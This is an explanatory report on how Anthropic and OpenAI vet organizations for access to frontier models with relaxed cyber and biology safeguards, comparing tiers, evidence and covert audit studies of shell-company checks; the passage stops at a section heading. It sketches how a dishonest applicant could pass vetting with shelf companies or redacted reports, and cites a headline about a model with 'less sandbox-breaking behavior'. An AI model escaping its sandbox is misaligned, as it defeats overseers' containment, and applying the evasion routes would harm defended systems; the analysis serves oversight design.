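# Vetting organizations for privileged access to frontier AI models: what a one-time check does and does not establish

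## What privileged access is and who gets it

AI developers, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, make models and decide who may use them. They sell their frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time, with safeguards: refusals that come from training, filters that block certain requests, and monitoring for misuse. Some organizations get privileged access, which means the developer lets them use a model that the public cannot use at all, or an ordinary model with some of the safeguards relaxed. Developers grant this access mostly for work in computer security and biology, and they check applicants first. An organization that has passed the check is usually described as "vetted".

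### Why developers withhold capabilities and then release them

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the request "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example of dual-use work, meaning work that serves defenders and attackers alike. A programmer might send it to repair the code before anyone attacks it, and a criminal who has stolen the code could send the same words. The difficulty grows with exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break in. A defender often has to write one and try it on a test system to learn whether a flaw matters, but an attacker also wants a working exploit. A developer that looks only at the request has to turn away many honest users or help some dishonest ones, so it starts looking at who is asking.

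Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable is the public version, and Claude Mythos is the version with some safeguards relaxed. In Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, filters block exploit generation, most biology research and penetration testing (a simulated attack to find out how someone could break in), according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). When a filter blocks a request, an older Anthropic model answers it instead. Since Fable 5.1, the public has been able to use the model to look for vulnerabilities, but not to develop exploits for them, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Privileged access therefore covers whatever the public version will not do at the time, which can change between releases.

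Developers justify making exceptions mostly on grounds of timing. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of the Mythos class within 6 to 12 months, and warned in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that they could release them without safeguards against misuse. If attackers are going to get such tools anyway, defenders gain by having them first. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) calls this head start "a window of time to find and fix vulnerabilities". OpenAI had made a similar argument in February, citing the coming spread of capable open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In April it added an argument from fairness in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), rejecting the idea that a company should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and proposing objective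 criteria, with more of the checking automated over time.

Both companies sell the access they are arguing for, but their argument is reasonable. It has two weak points. First, a head start helps only to the extent that defenders use it to fix flaws. By June the first users of Mythos had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and Anthropic reported that the bottleneck had moved to verifying, disclosing and patching them. Second, the argument assumes that attackers cannot get approved access. An attacker who gets an approved account has the tool early and faces fewer filters than an ordinary customer, so the argument depends heavily on the vetting.

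### From an ID check to tiered programs

In April 2025, OpenAI took a modest first step by introducing Verified Organization status for customers of its API, the interface through which other software calls its models. Someone at the customer submitted a government-issued ID from a supported country, and each ID could verify only one organization every 90 days. IT Brew's *OpenAI’s API verification for orgs a ‘first step,’ say analysts* quotes OpenAI's explanation that a small minority of developers were deliberately breaking its usage policies. The status gave access to the newest ordinary models but relaxed no safeguards. In *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported that customers on the lower usage tiers could not use the o3 and o4-mini models without it. Avivah Litan, an analyst at Gartner, told IT Brew that anyone who thought a front-door lock was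 enough had "a false sense of security", because criminals hijack the credentials of users who have already proved who they are.

Privileged access in the full sense began on February 5, 2026, when OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, then its most capable model for security work. OpenAI called the program "an identity and trust-based framework". Security teams that wanted still more permissive models could ask to join an invitation-only group. On April 14 the company announced that it was expanding the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also added access tiers, each with its own entry conditions and permitted work. Customers in the highest tiers could get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant that OpenAI had trained to refuse less and that could examine compiled software for weaknesses without the source code.

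In early April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. It offered the model through Project Glasswing to nearly 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the security company CrowdStrike, as reported in Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. On June 2 it extended the project to about 150 more organizations in over fifteen countries, bringing the total to roughly 200. Anthropic chose partners based on what would happen if they failed, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

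A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone and gave Mythos 5 to organizations that already had the preview. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* noted the speed of this release. Less than three months earlier, the company had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for a public release. US export controls then halted access to Mythos 5 for a time, and a set of American organizations regained it first.

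OpenAI has changed its program's name, so sources refer to the same program by different names. In June 2026 OpenAI's help page *Trusted Access for Cyber* described the program as the "governance model" for Daybreak, the company's line of security products. In August OpenAI announced two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, and partnerships with 16 security vendors, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services*. By November OpenAI was explicitly stating that Daybreak Access is Trusted Access for Cyber.

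Anthropic also widened access over the same months. Its Cyber Verification Program had offered a single level of reduced safeguards on the less capable Opus and Sonnet models. In September the company announced that Mythos 5.1 would be available through that program and through a new Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government, which already had its first participants. On October 6 Anthropic expanded the Cyber Verification Program to three tiers, all of which include Mythos. In six months the company had gone from choosing roughly 50 partners to taking applications through an online portal.

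### Who can apply now

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI's guide to Daybreak set out who could apply for privileged access to do security work at the start of December 2026. Anthropic was also inviting life scientists to apply for Mythos, according to its product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

| Program and tier | Who can apply | Main permitted work |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organizations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that reported flaws are real |
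| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organizations only | Authorized penetration testing, exploit development |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organizations only | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Anthropic: Life Sciences Verification Program | Life sciences researchers | Professional biology research and development |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals aged 18 or over, enterprises, governments | Malware analysis, incident response, checking patches |
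| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organizations only | Penetration testing, controlled vulnerability research |

The table omits some finer restrictions. Approval for Daybreak Red makes an organization eligible for GPT-5.6 Cyber, but the newer GPT-6 Cyber requires separate approval. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model, keeps its standard safeguards for anyone in Blue. OpenAI is more selective than Anthropic in biology, limiting its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* to select institutions with OpenAI service agreements.

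Vetting applies to organizations that can direct a restricted model themselves, but many more benefit from these models without that access. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) explains that a security firm in the company's partner program can use a restricted model on a client's behalf, but the client does not gain access. Similarly, any customer on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can have Mythos scan code through Claude Security and receive findings and suggested patches, but cannot prompt the model. Anthropic reasons that the riskiest behavior occurs when a user can steer a model directly, and that someone who receives only a patch or an alert poses much less risk.

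### Three questions inside the word "vetted"

The word "vetted" covers three questions that need different evidence. The simplest is whether the organization is who it says it is. Anthropic asks for a legal name, an address and a business registration number. OpenAI may compare an applicant's details with official registration or tax records, according to its *API Organization Verification*. These facts rarely change, and an outsider can look most of them up.

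Whether the organization is fit to hold the access is harder to judge. Its work must need the relaxed safeguards, and it must be secure enough that the access will not leak. OpenAI weighs the intended use, the risk and the applicant's ability to strengthen security more widely. Anthropic requires applicants to state that they have certain protections, such as multi-factor authentication (a login that needs more than a password). The reviewer may accept a formal statement of this kind, called an attestation, without testing it.

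An approval check cannot establish whether the organization will use its access as agreed, because the use has not begun. The evidence is in users' later prompts and the model's responses, so it matters whether the developer keeps those records. Anthropic keeps them for 30 days by default for its Mythos models. Some customers have zero data retention, meaning the developer does not keep their inputs or the model's outputs. Anthropic lets eligible security customers keep that arrangement for now, and plans a system that will run automated monitoring on records in the customer's own storage. In April OpenAI warned that access to its more permissive models might come with limits on such "no-visibility uses".

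A good answer to one question does little to answer the others. A shell company with genuine registration papers can prove its identity but have no security work to do. A real hospital may have an excellent reason to want access but poor security, such as a password that half the staff know. A well-run testing firm can pass a review of its identity and fitness, then use the model to test a system without the owner's consent. If a login is stolen, someone else can misuse the account even though the organization has kept every promise.

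The onboarding check is the review an organization passes before it first gets access, and it can establish only identity and fitness. In point-in-time diligence, the developer confirms the facts on one date and plans no repeat. Continuous verification means using software, monitoring or repeated review to check, after approval, that the conditions still hold.

### Vetting an organization and vetting a person

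An individual's identity is fairly easy to verify. Someone who applies to Anthropic as an individual shows a physical photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, and the access covers only that person. OpenAI also requires a hardware security key, a small device needed to sign in. If users change jobs or lose their keys, their ID still identifies the person typing the prompts.

A business registration number identifies a legal entity, but the entity's employees use the model, and the developer may have dealt with only one of them. At Anthropic, an administrator submits one application for the organization and then decides who gets access. The administrator can add colleagues later without reapplying, up to 75 users in Red Team Access and 25 in Specialized Access, provided they belong to the team named in the application. Defense Access has no default limit, and on Anthropic's Team plan it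 applies to every user.

OpenAI's 2025 check blurred the distinction between verifying a business and verifying a person, since it used one person's ID to verify a whole organization. A poster in *OpenAI Non-Announcement* complained that the 90-day rule did not account for companies whose principals rotate. OpenAI now verifies businesses and individuals separately, and some of its products require both checks.

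"Organization" also has two meanings here. Reviewers examine a company, but approval attaches to a customer account, which Anthropic and OpenAI also call an organization. One company may have several of these accounts. Anthropic counts a customer's Claude account and its Claude Console account (for developers) as two organizations, and approval of one does not carry over to the other. Within an account, administrators can confine access to a workspace, a separate area whose members they control. These boundaries keep an approval from spreading through a large company by accident, but they do not address changes inside the approved account.

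Despite this, both developers reserve their most permissive tiers for organizations, probably because an organization can run background checks, manage its employees' devices and sign a contract worth enforcing, which a lone researcher mostly cannot. But more of what the reviewer relied on can change in an organization. Staff leave and others take over their accounts. A supplier gains a connection to the internal network, or the company moves its work to new systems. An investor buys a controlling stake, causing a change of control, which is a transfer of ownership that lets someone new direct the organization. All of this can happen within a year, under the same name and registration number. A developer that wants to catch such changes has to choose re-review triggers in advance, meaning events, such as a breach or an acquisition, that will lead it to reconsider approval.

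## What the application process checks

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish their entry rules, so an outsider can work out roughly what each company knows about an organization on the day it grants access. Reviewers mostly have what the applicant sends them and what is on the public record, and the rules give a fair idea of both. Outsiders can learn less from the rules about what reviewers do with this information. A company can ask for a certificate and barely read it, or ask follow-up questions that it never publishes.

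### Anthropic's three tiers

Every organization starts by describing its security work and accepting the program's terms. It also gives its registration details, and the person applying goes through the same photo ID check as an individual, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*. An outside company, Persona, runs the check and holds the images.

For Defense Access, the lowest tier, Anthropic asks an organization to attest to only two more things: that it uses multi-factor authentication, and that it replaces its API keys at least every seven days. (An API key is a secret string that lets software use the account, so anyone who copies it can use the account too.) From December 15, 2026, organizations in this tier will also need phishing-resistant authentication, such as a hardware key that will not work on a fake login page, and will have to stop using long-lived keys.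 Anthropic aims to decide within two days, which is long enough to match a name to a registry and read a paragraph about the team's work but leaves little time to test anything. A security tester who went through the program in April, when it had a single tier, also got an answer within days and wrote that the process "wasn't exactly robust" (Helton, 2026, *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*).

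The conditions are much stiffer for Red Team Access. The organization attests to phishing-resistant authentication, seven-day key replacement, company-domain accounts, devices that the organization controls, outbound network controls (limits on where its machines can send data) and background checks. It then sends evidence that depends on what kind of applicant it is:

- A company's in-house red team (staff who attack their own employer's systems to find weaknesses) shows that the company has a security program, names the team's lead and gives its rough size. It confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It also supplies one sign of skill, such as testers' certifications, published research or a redacted test report.
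- A government red team sends the same things, except for proof of a security program.
- An established testing firm needs one public credential in its own name. Anthropic accepts a testing accreditation, full membership of the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), authority to issue CVE numbers (the public identifiers for known software flaws), or recent credit for finding a flaw that has one.
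- A smaller firm without any of these has to show four things: a business registration at least a year old, public information about its testing services, at least two testers with offensive security certifications, and a redacted statement of work, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.

Anthropic says that matching one of these descriptions does not guarantee approval. It aims to review applications for this tier in two weeks, though in early December reviews were taking longer because of demand. An applicant who already qualifies for Defense Access receives that access while waiting.

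The listed requirements are uneven. An in-house team must provide evidence about its employer's own security, while a testing firm must provide evidence that it is genuine and competent, even though it holds findings from many other companies' networks. Some of the listed accreditations include a review of how the firm protects data, but a credit for one reported flaw does not. That credit has probably also become easier to earn now that Anthropic's public model will look for vulnerabilities.

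Applicants for Specialized Access attest to everything in the Red Team list, plus single sign-on (one central login that the organization controls) and malware protection on managed devices. They must also show that they are authorized to test critical systems and explain what Red Team Access prevents them from doing. Anthropic reviews every application in depth "in collaboration with the US government" and sets no target time for the review. It does not say which agency takes part, what that agency can see that Anthropic cannot, or whether it can refuse an applicant. A government partner could contribute information that documents would not, such as intelligence about who is behind a company, but the published rules do not show whether it does.

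Many holders of the top tier may never have gone through the current version of that review. In an earlier October version of the rules, Anthropic said that members of Project Glasswing would move into Specialized Access without needing reapproval for current models. Anthropic had picked those members itself, and in August it described the project as focused on operators of critical infrastructure that meet strict security requirements. They had therefore passed some check, but it differed from the one new applicants now face.

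The same version lists reasons Anthropic may turn an organization down. Some concern facts, such as whether Anthropic can confirm who the organization is. Others require judging whether a government could later compel the organization to hand over its access, or whether someone could divert the capabilities. Anthropic is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. No certificate settles questions like these, and a reasonable answer can change with a new law or a new customer.

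### OpenAI's two tiers

OpenAI describes the steps of its application process in more detail than the evidence it expects. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, any employee can start an application, but an administrator must approve and submit the form. Persona, which Anthropic also uses, then emails the contact named on the form to request "Know Your Business" verification, the company equivalent of a bank's identity check on a new customer. OpenAI then does its own checks of eligibility and suitability, and decides whether the organization may have Daybreak Blue, Daybreak Red or both.

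Daybreak Red needs a separate approval and what OpenAI calls "stronger verification". OpenAI does not explain in its public guides what makes the verification stronger, and the guides have no equivalent of Anthropic's list of acceptable certificates. They do require an organization to enforce single sign-on wherever it uses Red. By default, software can call GPT-6 Cyber only from network addresses on a pre-agreed list, and OpenAI verifies the required security setup before it gives access to the model.

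The Red decision matters far more than the Blue one. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) reports how often the company's models completed advanced requests, such as writing chains of exploits or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6 Cyber, which comes with Red access, completed 95.0%. OpenAI ran this test internally, but the gap is so large that its exact size hardly matters. An attacker mistakenly approved for Blue gets help with tasks like malware analysis, while one approved for Red gets a model that will complete nearly all of the tested requests.

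Much of OpenAI's protection comes from the contract. In the August version of the intake form, the customer warrants that every answer is true and promises to report material changes. A false answer or a failure to report such a change is a material breach. The signer certifies that they have authority to sign and that the answers are correct to the best of their knowledge after proper inquiry. If someone uses the approved credentials in violation of the terms and a third party sues, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs, and the usual limits on the customer's liability do not apply.

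These terms work well on a bank or a large software company, which has assets to lose and lawyers who will read the form before anyone signs it. They are much less effective against someone who set up a company to get access and plans to abandon it. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* states that the company's identity and use-case requirements "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and that they work alongside its other safeguards.

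### Checked, documented and attested

The developer can check some requirements against a source the applicant does not control. For others it has a document the applicant sends, and for the rest it has only the applicant's statement.

| Requirement | Who has to meet it | How the developer establishes it |
|---|---|---|
| Company's legal name, address and registration number | Organizations in both programs | **Checked:** business registration or tax records |
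| Identity of the person applying | Every Cyber Verification Program applicant; Daybreak applicants, unless an organization-level intake replaces it | **Checked:** government photo ID, sometimes with a selfie |
| Accreditation, FIRST membership, CVE authority or credit | Established testing firms seeking Red Team Access | **Checked:** public directory or registry |
| Testers' certifications | Smaller testing firms; an option for in-house and government teams | **Checked** where the issuer has a public directory, otherwise **documented** |
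| SOC 2 Type II report or ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | An option for in-house teams seeking Red Team Access | **Documented:** auditor's report or certificate |
| Cybersecurity section of the annual report | An option for in-house teams seeking Red Team Access | **Documented:** text that the company wrote |
| Redacted test report, statement of work or client reference | Smaller testing firms; a redacted internal report is an option for in-house and government teams | **Documented:** supplied by the applicant |
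| Multi-factor authentication | Organizations in all Cyber Verification Program tiers | **Attested** |
| Background checks, outbound network controls, organization-controlled devices | Red Team and Specialized Access | **Attested** |
| Malware protection on managed devices | Specialized Access | **Attested** |
| Advance permission for each test | In-house and government teams seeking Red Team Access | **Attested** |
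| What the organization will use the model for | Every applicant | **Attested** |

OpenAI says only that its review "may include" checks against official records, so it may not run them on every applicant. Anthropic lists an incorrect registration number among the reasons a check can fail, which suggests that Persona compares the number with a registry. Anthropic prefers links to sources it can check itself, such as a certification directory. It usually rejects LinkedIn profiles and screenshots, and it wants the name on the evidence to match the applicant's.

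The table's rows progress from who the applicant is to how it behaves, and the evidence gets weaker further down. A registry can confirm a company's name in seconds, but only the company knows whether it ran a background check on its newest tester, unless an auditor happened to look. The items the applicant attests to are also the ones that would matter most if an outsider tried to get in through the customer, since stolen logins and badly managed laptops are common ways to break into a firm.

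Developers can check some attested conditions themselves. Anthropic can see how a customer has set up its API keys, and *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* explains that Anthropic's software withholds a program from any workspace that does not meet the requirements. Under OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), individuals who wanted the most permissive models had to switch on a specific account protection, which OpenAI could see. Organizations could instead attest that their single sign-on was phishing-resistant. This was practical because a large company already runs its own login system, but it meant that OpenAI took a company's word for something it verified for individuals.

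### What a SOC 2 report or ISO certificate adds

The strongest evidence on Anthropic's list about an applicant's security is a SOC 2 Type II report. SOC 2 is a standard from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants for reporting on how a service company controls its systems. A licensed accounting firm examines the controls against criteria for security and for any of four optional categories the company chooses to add: availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy.

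A Type I report gives the auditor's opinion on whether the controls were well designed on a single date. For a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually three months to a year. For example, if the company says it runs a background check on every new employee, the auditor might pick 25 people hired during the period and ask for the record of each check. The report lists the tests and any exceptions, such as two of the 25 having no record. The auditor can still give a clean overall opinion if the exceptions were minor, so a reviewer who reads only the opinion page can miss them.

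A Type II report still leaves out several things that matter for privileged access. It covers the system that the company described to the auditor, which is often the product it sells, and may not cover the laptops and test network that the company's red team uses. The report can also leave out suppliers such as the cloud host, under what auditors call the carve-out method, and readers then need a separate report from the supplier. The auditor examines controls, not whether the red team asks permission before it attacks something.

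The report also covers nothing after its audit period. Suppose the auditor tested January to December 2025 and signed the report in February 2026. If the company uploads it to Anthropic in November, the newest evidence in it is more than ten months old. Companies often fill such a gap with a letter saying that nothing important has changed since the period ended. The company writes this letter itself, so the evidence for those months is its own attestation. Anthropic asks for "current" evidence but does not specify a maximum age.

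ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security risk. An independent certification body audits the organization and issues a certificate that normally lasts three years, with a lighter surveillance audit each year. The certificate gives the scope and dates but no test results. Claude Implementation's *What Certifications Anthropic Holds*, a consultancy's guide for companies buying from Anthropic, advises them to confirm that the certification body is accredited, that the scope covers the service they use, and that the surveillance audits are up to date. It also suggests asking for the Statement of Applicability, which lists which of the standard's 93 controls the organization uses, which it excludes, and why. The same advice would help Anthropic review its own customers, but for ISO/IEC 27001 its published list asks only for the certificate.

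An in-house red team can avoid both. Anthropic also accepts the cybersecurity section of the latest annual report, or a paid bug bounty program (one that rewards outsiders for reporting flaws) that has run for at least 12 months. US securities rules have required listed companies to describe how they manage cybersecurity risk since late 2023. The company writes the description and no auditor tests it, but lying in it is risky, so it is better than nothing. From a bug bounty, a reviewer learns that a company listens to outsiders about its products, but very little about who can use an employee's laptop. Because any one of these is enough, an approval shows only that the organization met the weakest of them, unless the developer records which one the organization used.

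Reviewers could use a SOC 2 report for more than Anthropic requires. Auditors routinely test login controls and background checks, two of the things that Red Team applicants attest to. A reviewer who compared the report with the attestations could treat both as documented rather than only attested, at least for the systems that the auditor examined. Anthropic does not say whether its reviewers do this. They usually could not do it for testing firms, because Anthropic does not ask those firms for a SOC 2 report.

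### A small testing firm applies

A hypothetical penetration-testing firm has eight employees, five of them testers. It registered as a company in 2023 and has no accreditation, FIRST membership or CVE credit. In early December 2026, its owner applies for Red Team Access through the firm's Claude Console account, using an email address at the firm's domain.

The owner passes the photo ID check and enters the registration number. To meet the conditions for a smaller firm, the owner links to the firm's services page and two testers' certification records. The owner then uploads a test report from June with the client's name and network details blacked out, attests to the six security controls and accepts the terms. Suppose Anthropic finds nothing wrong and approves the firm.

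On approval day Anthropic has good grounds to believe that:

- a company with this name and number exists, and registered more than a year ago;
- the applicant is the person on the ID and controls the firm's account;
- two named people passed recognized exams in offensive security, if the issuers' directories confirm it;
- the firm presents itself to the public as a testing business.

It has taken on trust that:

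- the two certified testers still work there, since a certificate directory normally records who passed an exam and not who employs them;
- the June report describes a real test, on a real client that agreed to it;
- all six security controls exist and apply to everyone who will use the model;
- the other three testers are who the firm says they are;
- nobody unknown to Anthropic owns or directs the firm, because a registration number does not always reveal that;
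- the firm will do the work it described.

A testing firm owes its clients confidentiality, so it must redact their names from any report it submits, and Anthropic is right not to ask for them. But without a name, the reviewer cannot call the client to check the report. Anthropic accepts a client reference instead, which would allow that call, but the firm chooses which to provide, and a dishonest firm would choose the report.

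Someone could deliberately meet these requirements without much difficulty. Registration agents in many countries sell "shelf companies", which were registered years ago and left unused, so a buyer can meet the one-year rule in an afternoon. A website is cheap. The two certified testers are the hardest part to fake, because the applicant has to name real people. Whether reviewers would catch such a fake depends on how they work in practice, which can't be determined from the rules.

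There is still a good case for the lighter route. Small firms test the clinics, schools and local businesses that large firms consider too small, and many could not afford an audit to get a model license. If Anthropic required a SOC 2 report from everyone, it would keep out many honest firms and some dishonest ones, though probably not the best-funded dishonest ones. The larger firm, with a single CVE credit, may send less evidence than the small one, which seems harder to defend.

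### What one approval covers

An approval covers only one customer account and only the work the applicant described. Fintable, a customer, published the notice it received from Anthropic in September under the earlier single-tier program. The notice, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), limits the change in safeguards to "the use cases you described in your submission". Some work, including ransomware development and mass data theft, stays off limits whatever the applicant wrote. Anthropic may also narrow or revoke the approval if the customer's activity falls outside the approved uses.

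Reviewers use the description of intended work to decide whether the applicant has a real need, and the description later sets the limits of what the applicant may do. A vague description makes those limits harder to apply, because almost any request will seem to fit. Applicants cannot edit the application, including this description, once they have submitted it.

The invented firm now has a problem. By default, Anthropic allows only internal use, meaning security work on an organization's own code, products and infrastructure, along with bug bounty research that it does independently. The firm makes its living from other people's systems. Before it can use the model for a paying client, it has to apply again, and Anthropic sorts these applications by how close the client gets to the model:

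- In a managed service, the firm's staff run the model and the client receives only finished work that they have reviewed. Anthropic accepts applications and aims to answer in about a week.
- In a constrained product, clients use a tool that the firm built for defensive work, but cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic accepts applications for Defense Access only, and the developer has to keep the usage records.
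- Any other product, such as one that lets clients write their own prompts, is not yet open to applications.

Each service or product needs its own approval. For a managed service, the firm explains how the service runs, who operates the model and what clients receive. It also names a security contact and a company officer who signs off. In the earlier October version, Anthropic also had the firm confirm six security commitments but did not list them there. Serving clients without this second approval breaches the program's terms and is grounds for removal.

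OpenAI similarly lets an organization with Daybreak Red use it for its own team's security work but excludes "externally offered security services", which is what a penetration-testing firm sells. Firms that want to serve clients instead register interest in OpenAI's partner program, and OpenAI contacts the ones whose work it thinks is a good fit.

### Clients and suppliers outside the check

In the second application, as Anthropic describes it, the firm does not list its clients. Anthropic approves the service, and the firm then decides whom to serve. Anthropic may therefore know the firm reasonably well but know nothing about the companies it will work for next year.

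There is some justification for not vetting the clients, because they never prompt the model. Customers do prompt it on coding platforms and other third-party tools built on Claude, and there Anthropic requires each customer that wants relaxed safeguards to apply in its own name. The developers are vetting whoever writes the prompts, which is sensible if they can vet only one group.

The application process leaves a gap around permission. Suppose a client asks an approved testing firm to test a competitor's web server and sends a letter falsely claiming to own it. If the firm doesn't check, its staff will attack a stranger's system with a model that no longer refuses such work, and the developer will see only an approved user doing what looks like approved work. The only real check on the client is the firm's own habit of confirming who owns a target before testing it. Anthropic requires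 in-house and government teams to confirm that someone with authority approves each test. Its evidence lists for testing firms don't include this requirement, although those firms' clients are the most likely to mislead them. The security commitments, which Anthropic does not list, may cover this. The firm's findings report can also cause trouble after delivery, because it may include a working demonstration of the flaw and the client can forward it to anyone.

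Suppliers get even less attention, except for outside testers. Anthropic tells outside testing firms to apply for themselves, so a company cannot simply pass its access to a contractor. OpenAI's contract similarly lets the customer give access only to its own staff who need it, bars it from sharing credentials with third parties without written consent, and makes it responsible for everything anyone does with those credentials.

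Those terms govern suppliers who use the model, but many suppliers who never use it can still access the accounts or computers of people who do. Our invented firm probably rents its email and login system from one company and pays another to manage its laptops. A technician at the second company may be able to install software on any tester's machine, including one that is signed in to the approved workspace. The firm could still truthfully attest that it controls its devices and has run background checks on its staff, and Anthropic's list of what to prepare has no item about outside technicians with this kind of access.

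## Covert tests of one-time vetting

The direct way to measure how often reviewers approve an organization that should fail is to send in fake applicants without warning the reviewers and count how many they approve. The published entry rules do not show this rate. AI access programs are less than a year old, and all of the tests below took place in other fields. Academics have tested company-formation agents and banks, and investigators working for the US Congress have tested nuclear regulators and a program that gives away surplus military equipment.

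### Global Shell Games

A shell company has no real business of its own. Most serve legal purposes, such as holding assets, but one that nobody can trace to its owner is very useful to a money launderer or a corrupt official. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, therefore expects countries to make sure that the authorities can find a company's real owner. In practice this depends on the agents who set up companies for clients, because usually nobody else can ask the clients for identification.

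In 2010 and 2011 the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether agents do ask for identity documents, and published the results in 2012 as *Global Shell Games*. They searched Google for agents in every country and found 3,773, almost half in the United States. They then sent 7,466 emails in the names of 21 invented consultants. Each consultant wanted a company for ordinary reasons (lower taxes, limited liability, confidentiality) and asked what it would cost and which identity documents the agent needed.

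The emails came in 12 versions. The researchers assigned them to agents at random, so they could attribute differences in the replies to the wording. These versions matter most here:

- In the baseline version, the client came from one of eight small, rich countries with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand.
- In the corruption version, the client came from a country with a reputation for corruption, such as Turkmenistan or Equatorial Guinea, and worked in government procurement.
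- In the terrorism version, the client was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen and worked in Saudi Arabia for a Muslim charity.
- In other versions, the client mentioned the identification rule, mentioned the rule and the penalties for breaking it, or offered to pay extra for confidentiality.

The researchers counted a reply as compliant if the agent asked for a certified copy of a government photo ID, and as partly compliant if it asked for weaker identification. They never bought a company, so they measured only what agents said they would require. An agent who asked for a passport might still have accepted an invalid one.

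Most emails got no answer. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports that 22% of the replies asked for no identification, another 26% asked for something weaker than a certified copy, about a quarter asked for a certified copy, and the rest were refusals. The 2012 paper also gives the average number of agents a client would have to approach before one offered a company without asking for identification. This "Dodgy Shopping Count" was about 8 in rich countries, 12 in developing countries and 25 in tax havens. In a separate American sample, only 10 of the 1,722 firms asked for certified ID. Several of the countries that regulate these agents had near-perfect records, and some of those countries are poor or small, so the identification rule does not seem expensive to enforce.

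### Riskier-looking clients

Under international rules, agents should scrutinize riskier clients more closely. The table shows results for the main international sample as shares of all emails sent.

| Client in the email | Emails | No ID required | Weaker ID | Certified ID | Refused | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1,118 | 8.7% | 16.5% | 18.9% | 11.1% | 44.9% |
| Corruption risk | 429 | 8.9% | 14.0% | 15.2% | 8.4% | 53.6% |
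| Terrorism risk | 425 | 5.4% | 11.1% | 15.3% | 10.1% | 58.1% |
| Offers to pay extra | 381 | 6.0% | 17.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 49.9% |
| Mentions the rule | 391 | 9.0% | 16.4% | 16.9% | 9.2% | 48.6% |
| Mentions the rule and penalties | 383 | 7.6% | 19.3% | 15.9% | 7.6% | 49.6% |

The client who looked corrupt was as likely as the baseline client to get an offer with no questions asked. The client who looked like a terrorist financier was less likely to get one, mostly because more agents ignored the email. Agents who did reply were hardly stricter, with 37% asking this client for certified ID, compared with 34% for the baseline client.

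To see whether silence was a polite way of refusing, the researchers sent a harmless follow-up to agents who had never replied, asking only whether they were still in business. More than 90% ignored that too, so most of the silence had nothing to do with risk. But the terrorism-risk profile probably did cause the extra 13 percentage points of silence that client met, because profiles were assigned at random.

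Reminding agents of the rule did not make them follow it. An offer of extra money lowered the share who asked for certified ID from 18.9% to 14.2%. In the American sample, mentioning that the Internal Revenue Service enforces disclosure cut the share of offers that required no ID from 11.1% to 7.6%. Mentioning FATF penalties elsewhere made no significant difference. Agents seem to respond to the threat of enforcement when they expect the enforcer to contact them.

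The risk signals in this experiment were crude. An honest consultant from Yemen would trigger them, and a careful criminal would avoid them by posing as a Norwegian. The baseline row therefore matters most for such a criminal, and in that row nearly 9% of emails led directly to an offer of an untraceable company.

The team repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 emails. Governments had tightened their rules in the meantime, but the share of emails that led to a no-ID offer rose from 8.7% to 10%, and the share that led to a request for certified ID fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. The two pools of agents differed, so Findley and colleagues treat the decline as tentative, but they saw no sign of improvement. They noted that the new public registers of company owners did not require proof. The British register listed a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". Matching an application to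 an unverified register shows only that the applicant gave the same information to both.

The same three researchers later used 12 shell companies they had incorporated to request accounts from about 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediary firms, according to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists' *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021). The banks and firms ignored or refused more requests that showed signs of terrorism financing. Otherwise, neither the risk profile nor the companies' stated revenue, which ranged from $500,000 to $30 million a year, made much difference. About a third of the replies that requested documents did not specify that the documents had to identify the real owner, so a representative's passport might have been enough. AI developers' ID checks on applicants have a similar gap.

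Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) suggest in *Banking bad?* that banks fall into the habit of handling every customer by the same script. That would explain why neither risk nor reward changed how they responded. Any reviewer working through a queue with a checklist could develop the same habit.

### Fictitious firms and radioactive materials

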